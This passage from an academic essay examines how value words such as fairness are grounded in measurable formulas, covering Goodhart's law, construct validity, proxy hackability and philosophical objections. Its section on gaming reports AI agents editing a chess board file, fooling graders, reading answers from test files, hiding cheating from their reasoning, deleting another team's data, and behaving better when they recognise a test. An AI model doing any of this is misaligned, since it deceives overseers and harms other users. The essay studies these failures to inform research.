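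If the scheme adopts Ana's ranking, it matches Ana on all three pairs but Ben and Carla on only one pair each. That is five matches out of nine, a coherence of about 0.56. Ben's and Carla's rankings also score 5/9, and the remaining strict rankings score 4/9. The best shared grounding is therefore hardly better than tossing a coin for each pair. It also matches one member's ranking completely, though the data give no reason to choose that member over the others.

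Such cycles are unusual in small groups. If three people ranked three options at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings would produce one. But coherence can be low without a cycle. If half of a community ranks the options in the reverse order of the other half, every strict ranking has a coherence of 0.5.

When coherence is low, it may be better to split the word into separate values. The scheme could treat "equal workload" and "consideration for busy people" as two values, each with its own grounding, and let members weight them differently. This turns a dispute about meaning into one about importance, which value systems can represent. But the scheme then has no single score for fairness, and the members may still argue about which of the two values should be called fairness.

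### Averaging the rivals

A group can also give each option the average of its members' scores for the value, a method Sierra and colleagues describe. Averaging gives every member equal weight, and it works well when the scores are slightly different estimates of the same thing. If the scores come from opposed definitions, the average may not match any member's view.

Without a tax, the round in which Ana exploits Ben after they have both cooperated scores −0.6 under strict equality and 0.6 under pure gain, so the average is 0. Under the progressive tax, the scores are −0.571 and 0.571, which still average 0. Averaging therefore represents two people with strong and opposite views about the round and the tax as a group that is indifferent to both.

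Osman and d'Inverno suggest combining people's value taxonomies instead, by calculating how important each property is to the group. The method they point to can follow different ethical principles. A utilitarian version maximises total satisfaction, while an egalitarian version protects the members who would be least satisfied. Using this method to settle what "fairness" means is slightly circular, because someone must first choose a fair way to combine the members' views.

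### Negotiating rules instead of meanings

People can often agree on a rule without agreeing on why it is good. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, agents with separate groundings negotiate norms. Each goal has a threshold, so an agent looks for a satisfactory outcome rather than the best possible one. If one agent grounds equality in the Gini index and another in the income of the poorest tenth, they can agree on a tax code that meets both thresholds.

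Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues (2021), in *Nova*, built a program that negotiates like this. The agents share a vocabulary, but each keeps a private account of what promotes each value. In a sample negotiation, a government agency asks a hospital for unrestricted access to patient records, and the hospital responds with a complete ban. The agency then limits its request to patients involved in a national security case. The hospital accepts that condition but limits access to a single officer.

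Sixteen computer science students played the agency in negotiations with this program and with a simpler one. Aydoğan and colleagues scored each agreement from 0 to 1 by how well it served the two sides on average. Their program averaged 0.50 in both versions of the task, compared with 0.28 and 0.33 for the simpler one. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 95% level, which isn't surprising with seven students in one version and nine in the other. The experiment also didn't test whether people who disagree about what privacy means can reach an agreement, because the students were told what to want and the conflict was between privacy and national security.

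In the COMPAS dispute, negotiators could change what happens to people labeled high-risk. Chouldechova notes that some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. If the label led to a training place instead of a longer sentence, a false positive would do much less harm, and the two sides would have less to fight over.

Negotiation can fail if each side insists on its own idea of a fair deal. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) therefore recommends agents that can follow more than one norm, depending on the circumstances. It acknowledges that flexible agents may still disagree about the higher-order norm that determines when to switch. A flexible agent may also give way every time it meets a stubborn one.

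### Arguing about the meaning

People sometimes change their minds about what a value involves, and Van der Weide and colleagues give software a way to argue about this. In their house-buying example, an agent can argue that a downtown house is more fun because it is more central and centrality contributes to fun. The rule behind this argument allows exceptions. An opponent can deny that the house is central, argue that the other house is more fun because it is closer to nature, or say that centrality doesn't add to fun here because the street is so noisy.

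This locates the disagreement more precisely than comparing scores does. If the agents disagree about where the house is, they can check a map. If they disagree about whether centrality matters, one of them may change its view after considering noise it had overlooked.

*Meaning Negotiation as Inference* (2011) studies agents that negotiate the meaning of ordinary words. In one example, Alice and Bob define "vehicle" differently, and Bob doesn't know whether a vehicle has a tow bar. The agents already agree on how to resolve such differences, which people in a political dispute often don't.

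Value words are also harder to give up. Bob loses little by accepting Alice's definition of "vehicle", but a defendant who lets a court call the court's tool "fair" because of its precision gives up a powerful word for criticizing it. Gallie thought that arguments over contested concepts could be rational and improve each side's understanding without ever producing a winner, so a system can't always wait for the argument to be settled before it acts.

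### Testing a decision under every rival

A group may not need to settle what a value means if one option does well under all of its rival groundings. McKinlay and colleagues have a similar test for options that affect several values. An option is *credulously acceptable* if at least one acceptable argument supports it, and *sceptically acceptable* if it can replace any other option in every acceptable argument. When it rains on the garden, turning the sprinkler on is only credulously acceptable, while leaving it off is sceptically acceptable because the garden gets watered and no water is wasted.

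This test compares different values, but a designer could also use it to compare rival groundings of one value by treating each grounding as a separate value. In the tax game, the progressive tax is best or tied for best under all four definitions if Ben always cooperates or always defects, so Ana and Ben could adopt it in those cases without agreeing on what equality is. If Ana always cooperates, no rule passes the test, because the progressive tax is worst for pure gain and the other two rules do worse than it under strict equality.

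The outcome depends on which rival definitions are included, since a single eccentric one can block every option. The distinction between a concept and its conceptions can help identify which to exclude. Pure gain, for example, isn't a conception of equality. Without it, no other rule beats the progressive tax under any remaining definition in the results that Sierra and colleagues report. Someone still has to decide what to exclude, and people may try to exclude a definition because they dislike its results.

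No realistic tool can equalise precision, miss rates and false positive rates across groups A and B, but some changes would improve all three measures in both groups. If the tool's precision rose from 80% to 90% and its miss rate fell from 20% to 10% in both groups, the false positive rate would fall from 20% to 10% in one group and from 5% to 2.5% in the other, halving the gap between them.

Even when no option passes, the test shows which groundings the choice depends on, if someone publishes the results. A court that reported only its tool's precision would hide the gap in false positive rates. For this reason, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports at least two fairness measures in each area it studies. It also describes a case in which researchers resampled hiring data to give the groups equal base rates. The usual measures then seemed to show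 parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

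## Does grounding a value avoid the problem of proxies?

In the resampled hiring data, the fairness measures no longer measured what people wanted to know, which is how a proxy fails. Someone who writes an explicit grounding might reply that their formula can't fail this way because it isn't a proxy for anything.

### When the grounding is the meaning

Osman and d'Inverno describe fairness as an abstract concept that "acquires a concrete definition" through a property that a system can verify. Because this property defines fairness, it can't mismeasure it in the way a thermometer can misread the temperature of the air. If the members of a help scheme agree that "fair" means making no more requests than offers, then a member with two requests and three offers is fair, and there is no further fact about the member's fairness for the app to detect. Similarly, checkmate defines a win in chess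 rather than serving as a proxy for one, so a player who delivers it has won even if they played badly.

For some words this seems right. If a scheme restricts requests to people who live "nearby" and everyone agrees that means within 500 metres, the scheme loses nothing by treating that as the word's meaning.

The rules of chess define checkmate, but a formula for fairness can be wrong, and the way people correct such formulas is good evidence of this. In the uHelp example, the designers changed the property when it blocked volunteers whom nobody had chosen, whereas no chess federation changes the rule for checkmate because the weaker player won. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also warn that putting values into operational form is "prone to misspecification", which would be impossible if the specification were the meaning. An agreement settles what the program will compute, but the formula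 can still fail to serve the purpose for which people agreed to it.

Even for a rule as exact as checkmate, a program has to rely on some record of the game. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told language models to beat a chess engine that was too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 model hacked its environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. It never won a normal game. The older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. Both models are now well out of date. Hacking was possible even though winning was well defined, because the program that checked for a win read a file that the model could edit.

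### Three tasks each

A grounding can therefore fail because the formula doesn't match the value or because the record doesn't match the world. A small example shows how optimisation makes a mismatch between formula and value worse.

Suppose a help scheme has two volunteers, Marta and Luis, and six tasks to hand out each week. Three of the tasks take one hour each and three take three hours each. The scheme grounds "equal division of work" in the number of tasks each volunteer does, although its members would say they care about the hours. If Marta does the short tasks and Luis does the long ones, the division gets a perfect score even though Marta works three hours and Luis works nine.

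Counting tasks is a decent rule of thumb. There are 64 ways to divide six jobs between two people. If a coin toss decides who does each job, the difference in tasks and the difference in hours correlate at 0.72, and the average difference in hours is 4.5. Twenty of the 64 divisions give each volunteer three tasks. In 18 of those, one volunteer works five hours and the other seven, and the remaining two produce the split of three and nine. An app that chose at random among the 20 would reduce the average difference from 4.5 hours to 2.4.

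Now the designers add a small reward for filling jobs quickly. Luis accepts any job within a minute, while Marta hesitates over the long ones. All 20 divisions tie on fairness, so the reward for speed decides among them, however small it is. Every week the app gives Luis the three long jobs. The fairness score is still perfect, but the difference is now six hours, which is worse than tossing coins.

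The formula also penalises the best division, in which each volunteer works six hours, because one volunteer must then get two long jobs and the other the remaining four tasks.

Members can exploit the count too. A volunteer and a friendly neighbour can post one shopping trip as three tasks, for milk, bread and eggs. Counting hours instead would fix these cases but create other problems, because a volunteer could work slowly, and an hour of carrying furniture upstairs would count the same as an hour of playing cards.

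### Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to break down when a government uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised a broader version that covers any measure people aim at. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to appear more selective.

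In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind such failures. In the *regressional* variant, a score usually reflects some luck as well as the value, so picking the highest score also selects for good luck. If value and luck are independent, normally distributed and vary equally, a volunteer who scores two points above average is probably only about one point above average in the value itself. In the *extremal* variant, the relationship between score and value can hold in the ordinary range but fail outside it. Someone who does four tasks a week probably works more than someone who does two, but someone who does 40 is probably doing very small tasks.

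In the *causal* variant, people change the measure without changing the value. Members of fair schemes may thank each other more often, but requiring everybody to send a thank-you message wouldn't make a scheme fairer. The *adversarial* variant involves other people or programs with their own goals, such as the universities and the volunteer with the shopping trip.

Writing the formula down helps a little with noise, because a formula gives the same result each time. It doesn't help with extreme cases or false causes, and it can help an adversary by showing them exactly what to aim for.

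### Construct validity

Psychologists have dealt with the same difficulty for much longer than programmers have. They call an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or depression, a *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the intended construct. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic account in 1955, for attributes that no single test result could define. A measure can be reliable without being valid. A task counter gives the same number every time it is run on the same data, but it may be counting the wrong thing.

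In 1927, the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that a concept means nothing more than the operations for measuring it, a view known as *operationalism*. On this view, a value word's grounding is its whole meaning, so counting tasks and counting hours define two separate concepts that share the name "fairness", and neither can be a better measure of fairness than the other. But the members who prefer counting hours can give reasons based on fairness, and fairness is what both sides were trying to measure.

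Jacobs and Wallach brought this framework to research on algorithmic fairness in 2021. They divide validity into several questions, four of which are useful for the task count.

| Question | Answer for the task count |
|---|---|
| *Content validity*: does the measure cover every important part of the construct? | No, it leaves out how long and how tiring the tasks are |
| *Convergent validity*: does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Fairly well with hours if coin tosses assign the jobs |
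| *Discriminant validity*: does it avoid picking up something else? | No, it also depends on how people divide a job into tasks |
| *Consequential validity*: what happens when people start using it? | Luis gets all the long jobs |

The last question makes the assessment account for Goodhart's law. Before the app began optimising, the task count had a correlation of 0.72 with hours, so a designer who checked only that agreement might reasonably have approved the measure. Once every division has three tasks each, the task count no longer varies, so it gives no information about the hours.

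### Medical need measured as cost

A program that chose patients for extra care in American hospitals is a well-known case of an explicit measure with poor construct validity. It was supposed to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but it ranked them by the expected cost of their care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed the program in *Science* in 2019.

The records covered about 6,000 Black and 44,000 white patients at one large hospital. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But among patients at the 97th percentile, the score above which the program automatically selected people for extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had less access to care.

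To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The error was in choosing to predict cost. The program's predictions were accurate, and no patient or doctor had gamed it. A hospital could have announced in advance that by "need" it meant expected cost. The definition would have been explicit, public and precisely measurable, but the sicker patients would still have missed out on the extra care. Counting chronic illnesses is better, but it is also a proxy, because an illness counts only if a doctor has diagnosed it.

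### When is a proxy impossible to game?

Skalse and colleagues give this question a mathematical form for reinforcement learning. $J_1(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ under the true reward function, and $J_2(\pi)$ is its total under the proxy. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

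In other words, moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ improves the proxy but makes the true result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*. A pair that ties on either measure does not make the proxy hackable. In the help scheme, the split of three and nine hours does better on tasks but worse on hours than the split of six and six, so the task count is hackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It earns a separate reward for each room, and its total reward is their sum.

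| True rewards | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone beats the other two rooms on the proxy |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: attic and bedroom beat the kitchen on the proxy |

In this setting, a designer can ignore details as long as together they matter less than any single thing the proxy includes. In the last row, the proxy ignores differences in importance, and the kitchen is worth more than the other rooms combined.

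This tolerance disappears if the robot can act at random. The proxy in the first row leaves out the kitchen. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, so its proxy and true scores are both 0.5. Another cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, so its proxy score is 0.4 and its true score is 1.4. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, even though the second has the higher true score.

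Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, if the set contains all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant across policies. The reason is that the total is a sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. If two rewards give different rankings and neither is constant, some small shift in these frequencies raises one total and lowers the other. Randomised policies allow shifts in every possible direction. It doesn't help to look only at policies that already do well on the proxy, because the same result holds there.

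A finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones, may contain no harmful shift. Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set has at least one nontrivial unhackable pair of rewards, but the designer's grounding and the value people have in mind may not be such a pair.

So a designer can't make a grounding completely safe by leaving out only minor properties. The theorem shows only that a harmful shift is possible, though, and training may never produce it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects it as too restrictive because it classes almost every useful proxy as hackable.

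*Correlated Proxies* defines hacking relative to a reference policy, such as current practice. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and it is hackable if optimising it gives a worse true result than the reference policy did. If the reference policy is tossing a coin for each job, the task count qualifies as a proxy, with a correlation of 0.72. Optimising it with ties broken at random reduces the difference in hours from 4.5 to 2.4, so no hacking occurs. With the reward for speed, the difference rises to 6, which counts as hacking. This definition fits ordinary usage better, and it also shows that the same formula can be safe in one system and harmful in another.

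### Gaming in current systems

An accident at Google was close to a controlled experiment on optimising a proxy in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent over the run, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

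Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features of the model's solutions that usually indicate cheating became 26% more common over the run. If they track actual cheating, silent cheating roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model's talk of cheating stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the drop in such talk in the original run. That was one small run, and no released model came from it. But the penalty had in effect grounded "not cheating" in not writing about cheating, and training improved the score while the behaviour got worse. Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

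A grader can have flaws even in mathematics, where the standards for success are unusually clear. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports on 100 Gemini agents that worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to fool the grader, and the trick spread to other agents in 27 minutes. In all, 14% of the agents cheated, although their instructions forbade it. About a quarter of the agents reported the cheating, which suggests that agents can be a useful check.

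Gaming also distorts tests of ability. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks, each of which ends when the model submits a hidden string of text. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing system's own files. Although the criterion for passing was explicit, more than a third of the passes didn't show the skill that the test was for.

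Cheating rates differ greatly between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
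| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using. Free space increased as requested, but the agent had ignored an obvious condition that nobody had written into the measure.

The lowest figures are encouraging because they show that gaming is not inevitable, even for very capable models. But they don't support the view that a grounding is the whole meaning of a value word. A researcher can identify cheating only by comparing the score with the task's purpose, and a model that rarely cheats is probably responding to that purpose as well as to the score.

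A measured rate of cheating is also a proxy for how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a test prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The share for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a few days' work on one environment. If they hold more widely, a low rate of cheating on a test that a model recognises as a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

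There is less evidence from outside laboratories. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, of which a language model labelled 217 as reward hacking and 87 as faking a metric. Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many tasks went well.

### Inspecting and revising the formula

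Defenders of explicit groundings can accept this and still argue that their proxies are at least easier to repair, because people can read a formula, find the fault and change it. The medical need example supports them. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the program's target with patients' health. When they trained similar models on the number of chronic illnesses instead of total cost, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. They also worked with the program's manufacturer on a version that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among selected Black patients by 84%.

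But even when anyone can inspect a formula, years may pass before someone checks it properly. The reversed inequality in the fairness property for uHelp appears in several versions of the work. Hospitals had used the cost-based program widely before outside researchers examined it.

Software can do part of the repair. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a formula that a person wrote and learns a correction from people's comparisons of behaviour. It proves that, under the theorem's conditions, the repaired reward isn't hackable by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. This guarantees only that optimising the repaired reward won't give a worse result than the reference policy. The correction can fix only what people notice, because it is learned from their judgements.

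The simplest revision is to add explicit prohibitions. When Kouremetis added a few lines that listed forbidden behaviours and warned of automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still cheated, four cheated more under some of the added instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure.

### Checking several measures together

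A second measure can expose a failure that the first one misses. If the help scheme measures both tasks and hours, it rules out the split of three and nine hours, because a split of five and seven is equally good on tasks and better on hours. The Google incident was discovered in much the same way. A count of suspicious words would have shown steady improvement, and only the features of the solutions showed that the model was cheating more.

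If a designer puts both measures into the reward as a weighted sum, the sum is just another proxy, and the theorem applies to it as well. Skalse and colleagues also cite a 2020 paper in which Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that optimising a proxy that covers only some of the features people care about can make the true result arbitrarily bad, provided that each further gain in a feature adds less value and requires giving up more of the others. Adding properties one by one therefore doesn't guarantee safety while any important one is missing. It seems wiser to keep at least one measure out of training and use it only for auditing, as Google did with its data on solutions.

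### Treating the grounding as evidence

*Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, makes the program uncertain about its own instructions. The program treats the designer's reward $\tilde r$ as evidence about the true reward $r^*$, and assumes that the designer chose something that worked well in the environment $\tilde M$ they had in mind:

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,r^*(\tau) \mid \tau \sim \pi_{\tilde r}\,]\big).$$

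Here $\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the behaviour that results from optimising the designer's reward in that environment, $\tau$ is a trajectory it produces, and $\beta$ represents how carefully the designer chose that reward. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate true reward.

Suppose the organisers of the help scheme tested their formula in a month when every job took an hour. Equal tasks and equal hours would have led to the same assignments, so their choice of formula is no evidence of which one they meant. When three-hour jobs appear, equal tasks can mean unequal hours. A cautious program avoids the split of three and nine hours, because it is bad under one plausible reading and no better than the alternatives under the other. The program could also ask the members.

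The evidence for this method comes from simulations of small, simple worlds. In the main example, the designer writes a reward for crossing grass and dirt and forgets that the real map also contains lava. An agent that takes the reward literally walks through the lava, while one that is uncertain about the reward and dislikes risk mostly goes around. The method needs the right interpretation to be among the candidates it considers. If the scheme's software has no record of hours, it won't consider them, however uncertain it is.

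### Limiting optimisation

The remaining option is to leave the grounding imperfect and optimise it less. Skalse and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the true reward first rises with the proxy, then drops suddenly while the proxy keeps rising. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built faulty proxies for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. Stopping before the drop would preserve the initial gains, but someone would have to know when to stop.

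A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, removes the need to find that moment. It picks at random from the best fraction $q$ of the options that a reference policy would produce, instead of taking the option with the highest score. Anything that happens with probability $p$ under the reference policy happens with probability at most $p/q$ under the quantilizer. In the help scheme, the 20 divisions with three tasks each are the top 31% of the 64. The split of three and nine hours has a 3% chance under coin tosses and a 10% chance under the quantilizer, while an app that also maximises speed chooses it every time.

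*Correlated Proxies* limits how far a policy may move from the reference policy and gives a guarantee in return. If $\tilde G$ is the gain on the proxy and $G$ is the true gain, both in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

$$G \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the new policy distributes its visits to states and actions. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and a $\chi^2$ of 4, the true gain is at least 1. If the designer pushes on to a proxy gain of 2.2 and $\chi^2$ rises to 16, the bound falls to −0.25, so the last small improvement on paper has used up the whole guarantee.

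To use the formula, someone must estimate $\rho$ by judging a sample of behaviour without the proxy. Caution also sacrifices more in some settings than in others. A help scheme loses very little by choosing at random among its 20 best rotas, but few patients would want a hospital to choose at random among the best third of their possible treatments.

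## Can measurable properties capture what a value word means?

The help scheme's members could fix a fault they found in their formula for fairness by counting hours instead of tasks. Some philosophers would say that no list of measurable features can be right, however often the members revise it.

### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore asked whether "good" could mean the same as a natural property such as "pleasant". His argument also works for "fair":

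1. If "fair" meant "divides the hours equally", then "This rota divides the hours equally, but is it fair?" would answer itself, like "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?"
2. It doesn't answer itself. A volunteer with a bad back could sensibly ask it.
3. So "fair" doesn't mean "divides the hours equally".
4. The same goes for every other measurable property, so fairness isn't a measurable property.

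The last step doesn't follow, because two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same property. "This is water, but is it H₂O?" was a sensible question until chemists answered it, even though water is H₂O. PhilPapers' *The Naturalistic Fallacy* notes that Moore did not sharply distinguish concepts from properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, Moore came to think that his early attempts to explain what made goodness "non-natural" were untenable.

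Moore accepted that all good things, and only those, might share some other property, as Väyrynen points out in *Shapelessness in Context*. A program that detected this property would correctly identify every good thing and nothing else. Moore would object only if its designer claimed to have defined "good".

The comparison with water is less helpful in practice. Chemists could run experiments on samples that everyone agreed were water, but nobody has an experiment that would settle whether fairness is equal hours. The reply shows that fairness could be a measurable property, but it doesn't show which one.

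Part of Moore's argument may also hold. McPherson (2015) reports in *Open question argument* that its most influential defenders now stress the role ethical concepts play in deciding what to do. Someone can agree that a rota's hours are equal without drawing any conclusion about what to do, but someone who concludes that the rota is fair normally sees a reason to adopt it.

### From "is" to "ought"

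Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that many AI designers make the related mistake of drawing conclusions about what is right from premises that only describe people. Their simplest example is the argument "Few people are honest, therefore dishonesty is ethical." A designer could add the premise that machines ought to reflect the values people display, but Kim and colleagues reject this premise because people often behave badly, and whole societies have condoned slavery.

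One of their examples is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. They suggest that the same method could produce a "demon wheelchair" that jostles people if the wheelchair learned on a crowded New York street. The wheelchair behaved well because its designers chose polite pedestrians for it to imitate, and that choice was an ethical judgement.

The Moral Machine website collected over 30 million answers to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Its designers left race out of the scenarios. Kim and colleagues call the result bad anthropology because it hides a widespread bias, and bad ethics because nobody evaluated the remaining preferences.

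This charge doesn't apply to every learned grounding. If experts compare car trips and an algorithm infers what they mean by "sustainable", the conclusion is about how people use a word, much like a dictionary definition. Kim and colleagues accept that merely summarising a culture's preferences involves no fallacy. The problem arises when a system acts on the score, because its designer then needs a reason to trust these judges on this question, and more of their judgements can't provide one. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes this point about training on human choices in general, since the data show what people chose but not what they ought to have chosen.

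Kim and colleagues propose a division of labour in which ethics supplies conditions that an action must meet and observation determines whether it meets them. They use three principles: generalisation, maximising utility and respect for autonomy. For an agent $a$ who plans to act for certain reasons, the generalisation principle requires

$$\Diamond_a P(E \land R \land T).$$

Here $E$ means that everyone has the same plan, $R$ that $a$'s reasons apply, and $T$ that $a$ takes the action. $P$ means "it is physically possible that", and $\Diamond_a$ means "$a$ can rationally believe that". The agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the same plan while the agent's own reasons still held. Suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren on every trip, emergency or not, to save time. If all ambulance drivers did this, other motorists might start to ignore sirens, and the siren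 would no longer save time. The principle sets the condition, and a survey of motorists could provide evidence on whether it is met.

The proposal still ends in facts that somebody can check, so it serves more as a way to justify the choice of properties than as an alternative to grounding. It depends on principles that Kim and colleagues sketch but don't defend in detail. Its logic also doesn't distinguish between degrees of risk. In another of their examples, a driver can brake hard to save a pedestrian even though a car is close behind. They argue that braking respects the autonomy of the person behind because a crash might not happen, "even if this improbable". A 1% chance of avoiding the crash therefore counts as much as a 99% chance. Braking may well be right, but a grounding of "safety" would need those probabilities.

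### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that some value judgements follow from facts alone. In her example, anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect can't consistently deny that it is rude, and calling it rude criticises it. If Foot was right, a grounding of "rude" could be true simply because of what the word means.

Critics reply that the same reasoning would make an overt sexual display "lewd" and therefore bad in a way. But people can agree that a display is overtly sexual and see nothing bad in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, it is unclear whether this refutes Foot, since a word can still apply even if people refuse to use it.

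Philosophers call words such as "rude", "cruel" and "generous" *thick*, because they seem to combine description and evaluation, while "good" and "wrong" are *thin*. "Fair" plausibly belongs with the thick ones, at least when people apply it to how they share things out. In 1981, John McDowell gave an argument that many philosophers have since applied to such words. For "cruel", it runs as follows:

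1. If "cruel" consisted of a neutral description plus disapproval, someone could learn from the description alone exactly which acts are cruel, without understanding what people have against them.
2. Nobody could do this well enough to judge new cases as competent speakers do.
3. So "cruel" doesn't separate into these two parts.

The usual explanation for the second premise is *shapelessness*, the idea that the cases a value word covers share no pattern that could be recognized from outside the word's evaluative outlook. Mocking a stammer, leaving a dog in a hot car and reading out a private letter have little in common physically, and it is hard to say what unites them without using "cruel" or a similar word. If shapelessness is true, any formula over neutral features will eventually misclassify a new case, because there is no pattern for it to capture.

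Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts are irreducible is also committed to *holism*, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count for nothing, or against it, in another. Holism would be a problem for the weighted sums in value taxonomies, because they give each property the same weight in every case. A formula can let one property change the effect of another, but holism sets no limit on how many such interactions it would need.

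The evidence for shapelessness is thin, however. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature and notes that McDowell claimed only to remove a "prejudice" against it. Väyrynen also argues that shapelessness wouldn't be unique to values. Perhaps all cases of pain have nothing in common except being pain, and likewise for belief. If so, "cruel" is hard to define for the same reason as many ordinary words, and programs can often recognise things that nobody can define.

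In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue against shapelessness, the view that the cases a moral word applies to share no descriptive pattern. People learn a moral word from a limited number of cases and then apply it to new ones, largely in agreement with each other. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that people must have learned to recognise a pattern the cases share, even if nobody can state it.

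Their example shows how descriptive facts can change a moral judgment. We hear that somebody broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and we judge it right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we judge it wrong again. A program that recorded only the broken promise and the life saved would reach the wrong verdict.

Defenders of McDowell can reply that what people learn to recognise is itself evaluative. Children, for example, may learn "cruel" partly because they already mind suffering. Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that words apply because of how things are, so the things a word applies to must have something descriptive in common. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) offers a limited defence of shapelessness, the view that they need not, against that argument.

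Language models can apply "cruel" to situations that nobody has described before, but this doesn't settle whether McDowell's second premise is true. The models learned from text by people who share the evaluative outlook, so they may have learned that outlook rather than a neutral pattern. Even if they did learn a neutral pattern, it may be too complicated for anyone to write down, which would favour learned groundings over handwritten ones.

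Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka offer a middle position that suits "fair" well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of their analysis, calling a distribution "just" means that it is good and that it has certain properties, *as a distribution*, that make any distribution good. The word doesn't specify these properties, and "equal hours" and "balanced give and take" are two ways to fill them in. This explains how people can share a word whose grounding they dispute. It also implies that a grounding is a moral claim about which properties matter, which the word's definition can't settle.

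### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose that there is a pattern. A program, or a child, still has to find it from examples:

1. Any finite set of examples fits many rules that disagree about new cases.
2. People teach value words through finitely many examples.
3. So the examples don't determine which rule a word stands for.

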